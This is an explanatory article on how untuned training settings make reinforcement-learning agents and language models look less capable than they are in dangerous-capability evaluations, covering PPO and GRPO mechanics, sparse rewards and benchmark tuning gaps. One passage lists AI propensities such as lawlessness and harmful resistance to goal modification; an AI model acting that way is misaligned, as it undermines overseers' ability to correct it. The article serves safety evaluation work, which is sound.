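# Under-elicitation of reinforcement-learning agents in dangerous-capability evaluations

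## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation of a reinforcement-learning agent measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. AI developers use the results to decide which safeguards a system needs and whether to release it. Some of the systems they test are reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and reward. Such an agent's score depends partly on training settings that the evaluator picks. If the settings are badly chosen, the agent may fail at a task that the same design would perform with better ones, and the evaluator then reports a score that is too low. This error is called under-elicitation.

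### One agent in a maze

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running experiments in the field, begins with an agent that learns to cross a small maze. At each step, the agent picks a direction to move from its current square. Its rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. The agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 on every other step. One trip from start to goal is an episode, and the return is the total reward from that episode, with later rewards counting for less. In this maze, each extra step multiplies the final reward by 0.99, so an episode of T steps has a return of 0.99 to the power T − 1, which is close to 1 for short trips and close to 0 for very long ones.

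At first the agent wandered. It reached the goal by chance in fewer than 200 steps, for a return a little below 0.2, then took so long in the next episode that the return was effectively zero. By the end it was reaching the goal in 15 to 17 steps, close to the best possible, for a return of about 0.85. Its policy had changed because the learning algorithm kept revising the agent's estimates of the return each move leads to, and the agent came to favour the moves with higher estimates.

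That whole process, from untrained agent to final policy, is a training run. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes the agent's random starting values, its random exploratory moves and any chance events in the environment. Changing only the seed produces a different agent. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. All the agents had the same settings and used the same algorithm, DQN, which stores its estimates in a neural network. Most finished with a return near −450, and some near −250. An experimenter who ran a single seed would most likely see −450 and not know that other seeds produce better agents.

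### Hyperparameters and where their default values come from

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter fixes before training, rather than something the agent learns from its data. Examples include the number of layers in a neural network and the learning rate, which governs how far each update shifts the agent's estimates. Recent algorithms have dozens of hyperparameters. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm with every value filled in a "fully-specified algorithm". They compare it to a subspecies of rat, and the algorithm with its values still open to the species. An algorithm can't be trained until its hyperparameters are set, so every experiment tests a fully-specified algorithm. But the claim people want to make afterwards ("this algorithm can't learn to do that") is usually about the algorithm in general.

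Few experimenters choose all the values themselves. They use the defaults from a software library or an earlier paper without adjusting them. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, starts its case study from the defaults in Stable Baselines 3, a free library. According to Patterson and colleagues, the people who released such code probably set its defaults using a small number of simulated environments. One suggested procedure for Atari video games, a common testing ground, was to tune the values on five of the 57 games and keep them for the rest.

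*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) derives more systematic defaults from a very broad search. It finds that a few settings usually account for most of an algorithm's sensitivity, but that these are not always the same settings in different environments. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm, but the pattern was less consistent across 57 continuous-control environments, where actions are quantities such as forces. Even carefully made defaults therefore depend on the new task resembling the old ones.

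An evaluation can miss a capability that an agent would have learned with different training settings. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an agent learning to park a car with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update changes the agent. The researchers tuned the settings until the agent could park perpendicular to the kerb, and the same settings worked for diagonal parking. Parallel parking failed, even after they adjusted the reward for it. A second search found that the agent needed different learning rates, larger batches of data and longer training, and with those it parked about as well as in the other two manoeuvres. If the researchers had stopped before that search, the agent would have appeared unable to parallel park. This was ordinary reinforcement-learning research on a harmless task,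 but an evaluator could make the same mistake when testing for a dangerous capability.

Default settings can also be adequate. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) varied one PPO setting from 0.01 to 100 on a task in which a moving cart swings a pole upright, and found no value that clearly beat the default of 0.2. Although this was only one setting on one easy task, it is a reason not to assume that tuning would greatly improve every untuned agent.

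### Capability, propensity and elicitation

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides safety testing into two questions: whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and whether it has the propensity, or tendency, to use its capabilities that way. Dangerous-capability evaluations address the first question. The paper suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims are bad. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, makes the same distinction. It lists offensive cyber skills and the automation of AI research as capabilities, and lawlessness and harmful resistance to goal modification as propensities.

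Capability is harder to separate from propensity in a test result than in theory. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities, such as different attitudes to risk, performed differently on the same tasks in predictable ways, so a raw score reflects both. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* acknowledges that skill and propensity are hard to distinguish precisely. It uses a working definition in which a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. This standard is demanding because the evaluator has to find the model's best performance, or a number above it.

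An evaluator cannot let an agent attack a real power grid. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, describes the usual substitute, in which researchers first set a capability threshold, the level at which access to the system would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. They then choose proxy tasks that should track that capability, and compare the system's score with the score that corresponds to the threshold. For an agent, the proxy tasks may be actual steps of an attack, carried out in a safe setting.

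Elicitation is an evaluator's use of training, prompting or tools to bring out a system's best performance. Under-elicitation occurs when the measured score is lower than the system would reach with more or better elicitation. Shah and colleagues say the evaluator should look for the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable effort at improving the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise under-elicitation, and match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

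The effect of elicitation is easiest to see in language models. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities in which Project Naptime gave a model new scaffolding, the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. Shah and colleagues put the improvement on that benchmark at up to twentyfold. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. These results are evidence that first scores can be far too low, but the gains came from prompts, tools and similar changes, so they don't directly measure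 how much hyperparameter tuning would add.

### Agents trained from scratch and language models trained further

An agent trained from scratch has no capability before training. An untrained network put in charge of attacking a practice computer system will act at random. All of the agent's eventual skill comes from the training run, so elicitation here means training, and a claim about the agent's capability is a claim about what somebody could train with that algorithm.

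A language model has already learned a great deal from text, possibly including the dangerous skill. An evaluator trains it further by reinforcement learning to bring out what it can do. Redwood Research describes this procedure as capability-specific fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model on some tasks that require the dangerous skill, by reinforcement learning or by imitation of good examples, and then tests it on others. Too little training may fail to bring out the skill, while enough training may teach the model a skill it never had. A developer can limit the second risk by making the training tasks deliberately different from the test tasks, but the training is then more likely to miss whatever was holding the model back.

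Not all definitions of elicitation cover both language models and agents trained from scratch. The AI Security Institute applies the word to work on a model "after it has been trained", which excludes agents trained from scratch. Covering both requires a broader definition that includes training. Even then, the two kinds of agent may fail an evaluation for different reasons. An agent trained from scratch with poor settings may never have learned the skill, whereas a language model may already have the skill but fail to show it because its further training used poor settings. Measurements of how much tuning helps one kind should therefore not be applied to the other without a separate argument.

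### The score and the default-to-tuned gap

The score of one training run is S(A, T, h, s), where A is the algorithm, T the task, h the settings and s the seed. For a language model, A also includes the model that the training starts from, along with its prompts and tools. An evaluator wants to know whether this kind of system, A, can do a dangerous task, T, but observes only a handful of values of S, usually at one h and a few values of s. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, makes the parallel point about language models that a capability claim is about one testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited the performance.

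Now average over seeds, and call the result M(A, T, h). Let h₀ stand for the default settings and H for the collection of settings that the evaluator tries. The default-to-tuned gap is

gap = (highest M(A, T, h) for any h in H) − M(A, T, h₀)

The tuning budget is the number of settings in H and the training runs and computing used to try them. A gap means very little unless its budget is stated. In an invented example, an agent under default settings breaks into 30% of practice networks. The evaluator tries 20 other settings with five seeds each, or 100 runs, and the best setting averages 55%. The gap at that budget is 25 percentage points. A second team with ten times the computing might reach 60% and report a gap of 30 points. Both gaps would be correct for their budgets, though neither team would have found the best achievable score.

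The number of trials in a search budget also doesn't show which settings the search could change. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) ran 21 searches, one for each combination of seven experiments and three environments, and continued each until 20 trials had finished. Five settings stayed fixed, including the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. The searches therefore could not find any improvement available from changing those five.

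The setting that wins a search also owes its score partly to luck. Patterson and colleagues give the example of 100 equally good settings, each tested with a few noisy runs. The highest average will still tend to exceed the true value, and testing 1,000 settings makes the overestimate worse. In general, the expected value of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expected values. Researchers commonly correct for this by rerunning the winner on fresh seeds and reporting only those runs. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen setting, but the search may have picked the wrong one, so the estimate tends to fall below the true maximum. A published gap can therefore be too large if the researchers skipped the rerun, or too small if they did it but had missed the best setting.

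No published study appears to have compared default and tuned settings on a named dangerous-capability evaluation. Most measurements of the gap between default and tuned performance come from ordinary reinforcement-learning research on games and simulated robots, so applying them to dangerous tasks requires extrapolation.

### What a falsely low score does

According to Shah and colleagues, the typical purpose of these evaluations is to argue that a model lacks the capability for serious misuse, "and so no mitigations are required". These mitigations include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its users, restricting access, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. They cost money and slow down useful work, which is a fair reason not to impose them on a harmless system. But if the score is falsely low, the developer may release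 a dangerous system without them and learn of the error when someone outside finds a better elicitation technique. Shevlane and colleagues propose also using the results to inform decisions about whether to delay or pause a training run, so a falsely low score can cause harm well before release.

A falsely low score need not lead to a wrong decision. Redwood Research notes that imperfect elicitation is tolerable if the developer keeps a safety margin between the measured score and the danger threshold that is wide enough to absorb the shortfall. If the threshold in the invented example is 50% of practice networks, the default agent's score of 30% appears to leave a margin of 20 points, which is too small to absorb the 25-point gap.

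## How can untuned training settings make an agent look less capable than it is?

A gap like the 25 points in the invented example can come from a single badly chosen setting. Patterson and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data, and the quality of that data depends on what the agent has already learned. An agent that acts badly collects uninformative data, learns little from it and keeps acting badly. How a setting starts this cycle depends on the algorithm. PPO is a good place to begin because its settings are well documented.

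### One PPO update

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to learn several times from each batch of experience. A PPO agent has a policy network, which gives each possible action a probability, and a value network, which estimates the return to expect from the current situation. Training repeats a cycle:

1. The agent acts under its current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once. The record of its situations, actions and rewards is a rollout.
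2. For each action in the rollout, the program computes an advantage, which estimates how much better the action turned out than the value network predicted.
3. The program adjusts the policy network so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It also adjusts the value network to fit the returns in the rollout.
4. After several passes over the rollout in small batches, the program discards it and the agent collects a new one.

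The advantage is built from one-step prediction errors. The error at step t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and V(s) is the value network's estimate for situation s. Suppose the estimate for the agent's situation is 0.40, and the agent takes an action that earns nothing but leads to a situation with an estimate of 0.50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.095, so the action went better than predicted. The full advantage adds the errors from later steps, with shrinking weights:

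Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Here λ is the advantage-estimation parameter, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, the advantage depends on the immediate reward and the value network's estimates. At 1, it also includes all the later rewards in the rollout, reduced only by the discount. A lower λ makes the agent depend more on a value network that may be wrong, while a higher λ makes the advantage estimates vary more by chance.

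PPO then limits the change with a clip range. If the policy gave an action a 10% probability during the rollout and the clip range is 0.2, raising that probability above 12% does not improve the objective further, nor does lowering it below 8% if the advantage is negative. This limit is loose, and Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* includes a note that clipping is not enough to prevent large updates. It offers a further limit that is off by default.

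### The defaults and the tasks they suit

The table compares the current defaults in Stable-Baselines3 with those of the library it replaced and with the settings Schulman and colleagues used for Atari games.

| Setting | Stable-Baselines3 | Stable Baselines (older) | Schulman and colleagues, Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.00025 | 0.00025, falling to 0 |
| Discount factor (γ) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
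| Advantage-estimation parameter (λ) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1, falling to 0 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rollout length per copy | 2,048 steps | 128 steps | 128 steps |
| Passes over each rollout | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Total training steps | user chooses | user chooses | 10 million |

The documentation for version 1.0 of Stable-Baselines3 lists the same default values as today's code. They match the settings Schulman and colleagues used on seven simulated-robot tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with a million training steps for each. The defaults suit tasks like these, which have continuous actions. Most of them also give some reward at nearly every step, so the agent soon finds out whether a movement helped. For Atari, where the player picks from a short list of buttons, the same researchers changed most of the settings.

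The defaults don't even suit all simulated robots equally. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) shows one PPO setting that does very well on a running robot and poorly on a swimming one. People who tune PPO for a particular task often end up far from the defaults. On Hugging Face, which hosts shared models and code, a settings file for a simple balancing task uses rollouts of 32 steps and a learning rate that starts at 0.001. Another file, for a simulated robot, uses a learning rate of 0.00003 and a clip range of 0.4. The two learning rates differ by a factor of about 33, and the default is between them.

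### How a setting can stop an agent learning

If the learning rate is too low, the agent improves so slowly that training ends before it has learned the task. If it is too high, one bad update can wreck a working policy. The agent then collects its next training data with the wrecked policy and may never again reach the situations it needs to learn from.

The clip range has a similar effect, since a narrow range slows each update and a wide one allows damaging jumps. In Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments, a range of 0.2 did better on average than 0.1 or 0.3, and removing the limit made the average score worse than a random policy's. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that the clip range, which researchers rarely tune, could decide whether an agent succeeded or failed at controlling a four-legged robot. The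 setting that mattered most varied by task. It was the learning rate for swinging up a two-part arm, the clip range for swinging up a pendulum, and λ for small grid mazes. An evaluator who tunes only the learning rate could therefore miss the setting that is limiting the agent's performance.

The entropy coefficient controls a bonus for varied actions. Stable-Baselines3 sets it to 0 by default, which turns the bonus off. Simulated robots can often do without the bonus, because their policies pick forces at random around an average and so keep trying slightly different movements. Without the bonus, an agent that chooses from a list (scan a machine, try a password, copy a file) can become almost certain to pick one action before it has ever earned a reward, and then it rarely tries the others. If the coefficient is too large, the bonus outweighs the task's reward and the agent keeps acting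 almost at random.

Rollout length determines how often the agent gets to act on what it has learned. With the default of 2,048 steps and one copy of the environment, a million training steps produce about 488 rollouts. If an evaluator runs eight copies to save time and leaves the other settings alone, each rollout contains 16,384 steps, and the same million steps produce only about 61 rollouts. Rollouts can also be too short. In a task that takes 2,000 steps, a single copy with 128-step rollouts would reach the end of the task in only about one rollout in sixteen. In the others, the advantages would depend on the value network's estimate of the rewards after the rollout ends.

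The total number of training steps has no default, so people often copy a number from an example. One example in the documentation for Stable Baselines, the older library, trains a pole-balancing agent for 25,000 steps across four copies of the environment. That is about 49 rollouts with that library's defaults, but only three or four with the defaults of Stable-Baselines3. The newer defaults adjust the policy more times per rollout, but the agent has far fewer chances to try out its revised policy.

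### A reward 500 steps away

With the default discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, compared with 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, with a discount factor of 0.999. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point by finishing a 500-step attack, or 0.01 points immediately for a trivial action that ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trivial action is worth more, so an agent that learned perfectly would choose it, and the evaluator would record a failure.

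When an agent trains on discounted reward, its objective differs from what the evaluator measures. A test of whether an agent can break into a network usually counts a break-in at step 500 the same as one at step 5. Patterson and colleagues recommend treating this kind of discount as a setting inside the agent and measuring performance without it. That corrects the measurement, but the agent still trains on the discounted reward.

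Raising the discount factor may not be enough, because λ shrinks the weights too. With both at their defaults, the weight on a later prediction error is multiplied by 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, for each step of delay. It is about 0.002 after 100 steps and less than one in a hundred billion after 500, even with a discount factor of 0.999 if λ stays at 0.95. The agent therefore has to learn about a distant reward through the value network, whose estimates rise first for situations shortly before the reward and then, over many rollouts, for earlier ones. This can work well, but only if the agent keeps reaching the reward during those rollouts.

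With a higher discount factor, the agent usually needs more data, because it has to predict returns over a longer period and more chance events affect those returns. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a discount factor of 0.999 will improve the agent's performance on every task.

### Long tasks with rare rewards

Many dangerous-capability tests require a long series of steps. An agent attacking a practice network, for example, may have to find a machine, obtain a password, move to a second machine and copy a file. If the reward depends only on the final result, an untrained agent has to complete the whole series by chance before it can learn anything from the reward.

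An agent that acts at random can have very poor odds of ever earning a reward. In an invented task that gives a reward only for making ten correct choices in a row, with five options for each, a random agent succeeds about once in 9.8 million attempts. A million training steps allow 100,000 attempts, so the agent has only about a 1% chance of seeing a reward during training. Changing the learning rate would not fix this. If the evaluator also rewards a correct first choice, the random agent earns that reward in one attempt out of five and can begin to learn.

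Until it receives a reward, the default PPO agent can drift in directions unrelated to the task. Stable-Baselines3 rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. When every reward is zero, the advantages contain only errors in the value network's estimates. Rescaling makes these errors as large as a real learning signal, so the policy keeps changing. With no entropy bonus, it may also lose the variety of actions it needs to find the reward.

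Results on Atari games fit this explanation. PPO, with the settings in the table, averaged 0 points on Venture and 42 on Montezuma's Revenge, two games with rare rewards, but did well on many games where points come often. These results don't show how often the same thing happens in dangerous-capability tests, but the same arithmetic applies there, and the default settings come from tasks where the problem hardly arises.

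### When every attempt in a group fails

A language model usually starts with some relevant skill, so it may succeed occasionally before any further training. Rare success still causes trouble for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. GRPO has no value network. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the program compares each attempt with the rest of the group. The advantage of attempt i is

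Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a single success in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure has about −0.4. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that question. A group in which all the attempts succeed gives no signal either, but that matters less on a hard test. Some versions of GRPO also include a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty can still change the weights when every advantage is zero. A widely used library sets the penalty to zero by default, according to its documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*.

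The chance of losing the signal is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. For a success rate of 1%:

- in a group of 8, the library's default, the probability is 0.99⁸, or about 92%
- in a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, it is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%

Larger groups help with each question but use more attempts. Eight groups of 8 use as many attempts as one group of 64, and the chance that all 64 fail is 53% either way. The evaluator mainly needs more attempts in total or a higher success rate at the start.

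One success in a group of attempts is still weak evidence about what to reinforce, because the update depends on that single attempt, including whatever was accidental about it (*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, 2026). *DRIFT* (2026) sets a practical standard that at least 80% of groups should contain both successes and failures, and reports that groups of 8 meet it only when the success rate is at least about 18%. A model that shows a skill once in a hundred attempts is far below that rate, although the skill could still matter a great deal to someone who can make a hundred attempts.

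Groups without a signal are common in practice. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates that 44% of the groups of 8 in its data had no signal, including groups where every attempt succeeded. A direct count from logged attempts came within two percentage points of that estimate. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a training run in which the share peaked at 85%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of questions with no successful attempt and the model's performance. This doesn't prove that the missing signal caused the poor performance, since a weaker model would both fail more questions and score lower.

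An average success rate can understate the problem. The 92% figure assumes a 1% chance of success on every question. If the model instead always solved one question in a hundred and never solved the others, its average would still be 1%. But every group would contain identical results, so no group size would give any signal.

The missing signal results from the training method and does not show that the model cannot learn. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference point, so that each failure counts as −1 even when the whole group fails. The model then learns to avoid what it just tried, which, under the paper's assumptions, slightly raises its chance of succeeding later. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and has it finish. This made many problems learnable that the model had never solved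 within a group. In a capability evaluation, this approach again makes it hard to tell whether training revealed a skill or taught it.

Length limits can also produce groups in which every attempt fails. By default, the Hugging Face library stops each attempt after 256 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Every attempt at a task that takes thousands of tokens therefore fails.

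### Finding the cause of a flat learning curve

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the amount of training. A curve that stays flat near zero can come from bad settings, a faulty reward or missing information. It makes sense to rule out the last two before searching for better settings, because on a broken task the search would fail at every setting and look like strong evidence that the agent lacks the capability.

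The reward is the easiest thing to check. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) trained agents on automatically generated tasks. Some generated tasks gave a reward of 0 to an agent that had done nothing wrong. The researchers kept a task only if a known solution passed its automatic check and three known failures did not. An evaluator can similarly run a scripted attack through the practice network and confirm that it earns the reward. The script should run under the agent's time and step limits, since a solution that needs 600 steps will never succeed in a task that stops after 500.

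Hidden information is a little harder to detect. The agent may need to know which machine holds the target file, or remember a password it saw 50 steps earlier, and a standard PPO agent has no memory of earlier observations. The evaluator can train a second agent with the missing information added to its observations. If the second agent learns under the same settings, the original agent probably lacked information it needed. The evaluator then has to decide whether a real attacker would have had that information.

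Starting the agent close to the goal is another useful test. If the agent learns to finish an attack from five steps away but not from the beginning, the reward works and the algorithm can learn from it, so the problem is more likely to be exploration, the discount factor or λ.

Training logs can also help identify which setting is wrong. Stable-Baselines3 records how far each update moves the policy, how often the change in an action's probability exceeds the clip range, and how varied the agent's actions are. A policy that hardly moves suggests the learning rate is too low. Large jumps followed by a falling score suggest it is too high, and a sharp early drop in variety suggests the agent stopped exploring too soon. For GRPO, the Hugging Face library logs the share of samples from groups with identical rewards. If that share is close to 1 and the average reward is close to 0, almost every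 group contains only failed samples.

The evaluator should also read some of the failed attempts. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines one group of eight failures that gave GRPO no signal. Four attempts reached the 8,192-token limit without ever using the available code interpreter, and a fifth reached it after one failed use. The other three used the interpreter until they reached the turn limit, and settled on a wrong method. A higher token limit might have helped some of the first five, but probably not the last three. All eight received a reward of 0, so the two problems looked the same on the learning curve.

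An evaluator can easily mistake an unlucky seed for a bad setting. In one experiment by Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of runs went very badly, and a batch of ten runs had a 60% chance of containing none of them. Similarly, if 5% of seeds produce an agent that can do the task, ten runs will all fail 60% of the time, and an evaluator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. Plotting each run separately also helps, because an average success rate that levels off at 10% could mean that every agent succeeds occasionally or that one agent in ten has mastered the task.

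If a curve is still rising when training ends, the evaluator stopped too early and the final score is too low. A curve that has levelled off is harder to interpret. Patterson and colleagues say that a curve which has been flat for many steps shows the agent's final performance, and suggest running the agent for longer to check. But when rewards are rare, a flat line at zero may only mean that the agent has not yet found the reward. The maze agent's curve, for example, stayed at zero for a while before it rose.

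Eimer and colleagues found that agents with good settings tended to learn quickly, while those with bad settings fell behind soon after training began. An evaluator can therefore save computing time by dropping poor settings early. But the study used standard benchmark tasks, most of which give frequent rewards. On a long attack with a single reward at the end, dropping settings early could discard one that would have succeeded later.

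Even if an agent fails to learn with many different seeds, the result applies only to the settings used. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a learning rule with a momentum term of 0.9. If it fails with one seed after another, a researcher can be confident that it fails at 0.9, but has learned little about 0.1 or 0.99. Tuning one algorithm also doesn't show what another could do. On the driving game Enduro, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms whose settings had been tuned for the Atari games as a whole. Those two scored 0, while PPO averaged 758 points.

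## How large is the gap between default and tuned agents on standard benchmarks?

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuning roughly doubled the typical score across 25 tasks, from 0.47 with a software library's default settings to 0.93. On this scale, 0 matches an agent acting at random and 1 matches whoever produced the training data. Differences between settings were far larger in other experiments, and in some, tuned agents did no better than agents with ready-made settings. All these experiments used benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing algorithms, such as video games and simulated robots, and none tested a dangerous capability.

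### Putting different tasks on one scale

Researchers need a common scale before they can average results over several tasks. Good settings on Halfcheetah, a simulated running robot, earn returns orders of magnitude larger than good settings on Swimmer, a simulated swimming one. A plain average of the two would mostly reflect Halfcheetah. Adkins and colleagues therefore compare each score with the other scores on the same task. They run many algorithms and settings, find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results, and calculate

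normalised score = (score − 5th percentile) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

If the 5th percentile is a return of 1,000 and the 95th is 5,000, a setting that averages 3,000 has a normalised score of 0.5. The best settings score a little above 1.

The score in this formula is the average return over all of training. A setting that makes the agent learn quickly therefore beats one that reaches the same level later, and can even beat one that ends up higher. That makes sense for comparing learning algorithms, but a capability evaluator cares more about the finished agent, since that is what an attacker would use.

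### Sensitivity and the default's shortfall

Adkins and colleagues define hyperparameter sensitivity as the advantage of tuning for each task separately over using the best single setting for all of them:

sensitivity = (average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (highest average score of any one setting)

If one setting is the best on every task, the sensitivity is zero. If every task needs a different setting, it is large.

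The default settings do not appear in this definition, but the default-to-tuned gap contains the sensitivity. To see this, add and subtract the average score of the best single setting:

gap = tuned average − default average
= (tuned average − best single setting) + (best single setting − default average)
= sensitivity + the default's shortfall

Here is an invented example with two tasks and three settings, using normalised scores.

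| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Best for each task | 0.9 (B) | 1.0 (C) | 0.95 |

The gap is 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. B and C tie as the best single setting, with an average of 0.70 each. The sensitivity is therefore 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, and the default's shortfall is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35.

The library's maintainers could remove the shortfall by making B or C the new default, but they could not remove the 0.25, because no single setting is best on both tasks. A default that is better on average may also help little on the task an evaluator cares about. If the maintainers chose C and the evaluator's task were Task 1, the score would rise only from 0.3 to 0.4, while a search on that task would have found a setting that scores 0.9.

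The split also depends on which tasks go into the average. With only one task, the best single setting is the tuned setting, so the sensitivity is zero by definition and the whole gap counts as the default's shortfall. An evaluator with one task can measure the gap, but not how much of it a better general-purpose default would have closed.

### PPO in 4.3 million runs

Adkins and colleagues used their measure to test whether normalisation makes PPO easier to tune, as researchers had suggested. Many versions of PPO normalise some quantity during training, such as the advantages or the agent's observations. The study compared plain PPO with six such variants on five simulated robots, varying four hyperparameters: the learning rates of the policy and value networks, the entropy coefficient and λ. Five values of each gave 625 settings. Each algorithm was run 200 times per setting on each robot,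 for three million steps per run. This comes to over 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor.

None of the six variants both raised tuned performance and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both tuned performance and sensitivity. Compressing the value network's targets lowered performance and may have raised sensitivity slightly. Normalising observations may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the uncertainty was too wide to be sure.

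On these estimates, all three advantage methods raised average performance when settings were tuned for each robot, but only one also improved the average of the best single setting, which equals the tuned average minus the sensitivity. That method, which Stable-Baselines3 uses by default, rescales advantages within each small batch, and it raised tuned performance by more than sensitivity. The other two raised sensitivity by more than tuned performance, so the algorithm would have done worse for someone who used the best single setting throughout.

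A sensitivity figure does not show how many hyperparameters need tuning. Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one depends on a single learning rate and the other on a dozen interacting settings. Adkins and colleagues therefore also measure effective hyperparameter dimensionality, the smallest number of hyperparameters that must change from task to task to reach 95% of the tuned average, with the rest kept at the values of the best single setting. For example, if the tuned average is 0.80, the target is 0.76. If tuning one learning rate gives 0.70 and tuning the entropy coefficient as well gives 0.77, the dimensionality is 2. In the experiment, some variants gained little after three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while others kept improving almost in proportion to the number tuned.

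Low dimensionality is less useful to an evaluator than it sounds, because Adkins and colleagues found the best subset of hyperparameters by looking back over the full set of results. An evaluator who could tune only two would have to guess which two.

The study found substantial sensitivity even though its five robots are fairly similar, and the comparison between variants stayed mostly the same when the researchers left out any one robot. Each average comes from 200 runs, so luck inflates the best setting's score much less than it would in a search with five seeds. But the exact sensitivity depends on the tasks, the spacing of the values tried and how scores are normalised. Adding several easy tasks, on which every setting does well, would tend to make an algorithm look less sensitive.

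The experiment could also understate PPO's overall sensitivity, because it varied only four of the 24 hyperparameters that Adkins and colleagues count. It kept the others fixed, including the clip range and the discount factor, although both can stop an agent learning. The experiment also doesn't give a default-to-tuned gap for Stable-Baselines3, because that library's default was not one of the 625 settings. Its default entropy coefficient is below the lowest value in the search, 0.001, and its default λ is above the highest, 0.9.

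### The worst value of each hyperparameter

Eimer and colleagues measured how much one badly chosen hyperparameter can reduce performance. They took three algorithms, including PPO, and varied one hyperparameter at a time, with five seeds for each value. The tasks included swinging up a pendulum, crossing small grid mazes and moving simulated robots. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases, and the drop in median performance was less than 20% in only 13 cases.

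Almost any hyperparameter can therefore ruin an agent's performance. But this compares the best values with the worst, and few people would start from the worst. The learning rates ran from 0.0000005 to 0.01, a 20,000-fold range, and the clip ranges included 0. A default normally falls inside such a range, so it usually trails the best value by less than the worst value does.

Changing one hyperparameter at a time can also miss improvements that require changing two together, such as a lower learning rate with more passes over each rollout. This may be a minor problem on simple tasks, since Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions on the two they examined in detail. Very different settings can perform similarly. On Acrobot, the two-part arm, two search methods reached similar scores during tuning with learning rates that differed by a factor of 50 and entropy coefficients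 that differed by a factor of 21. A setting's distance from the default is therefore a poor guide to how much better it will perform.

### Automated tuning against settings chosen by hand

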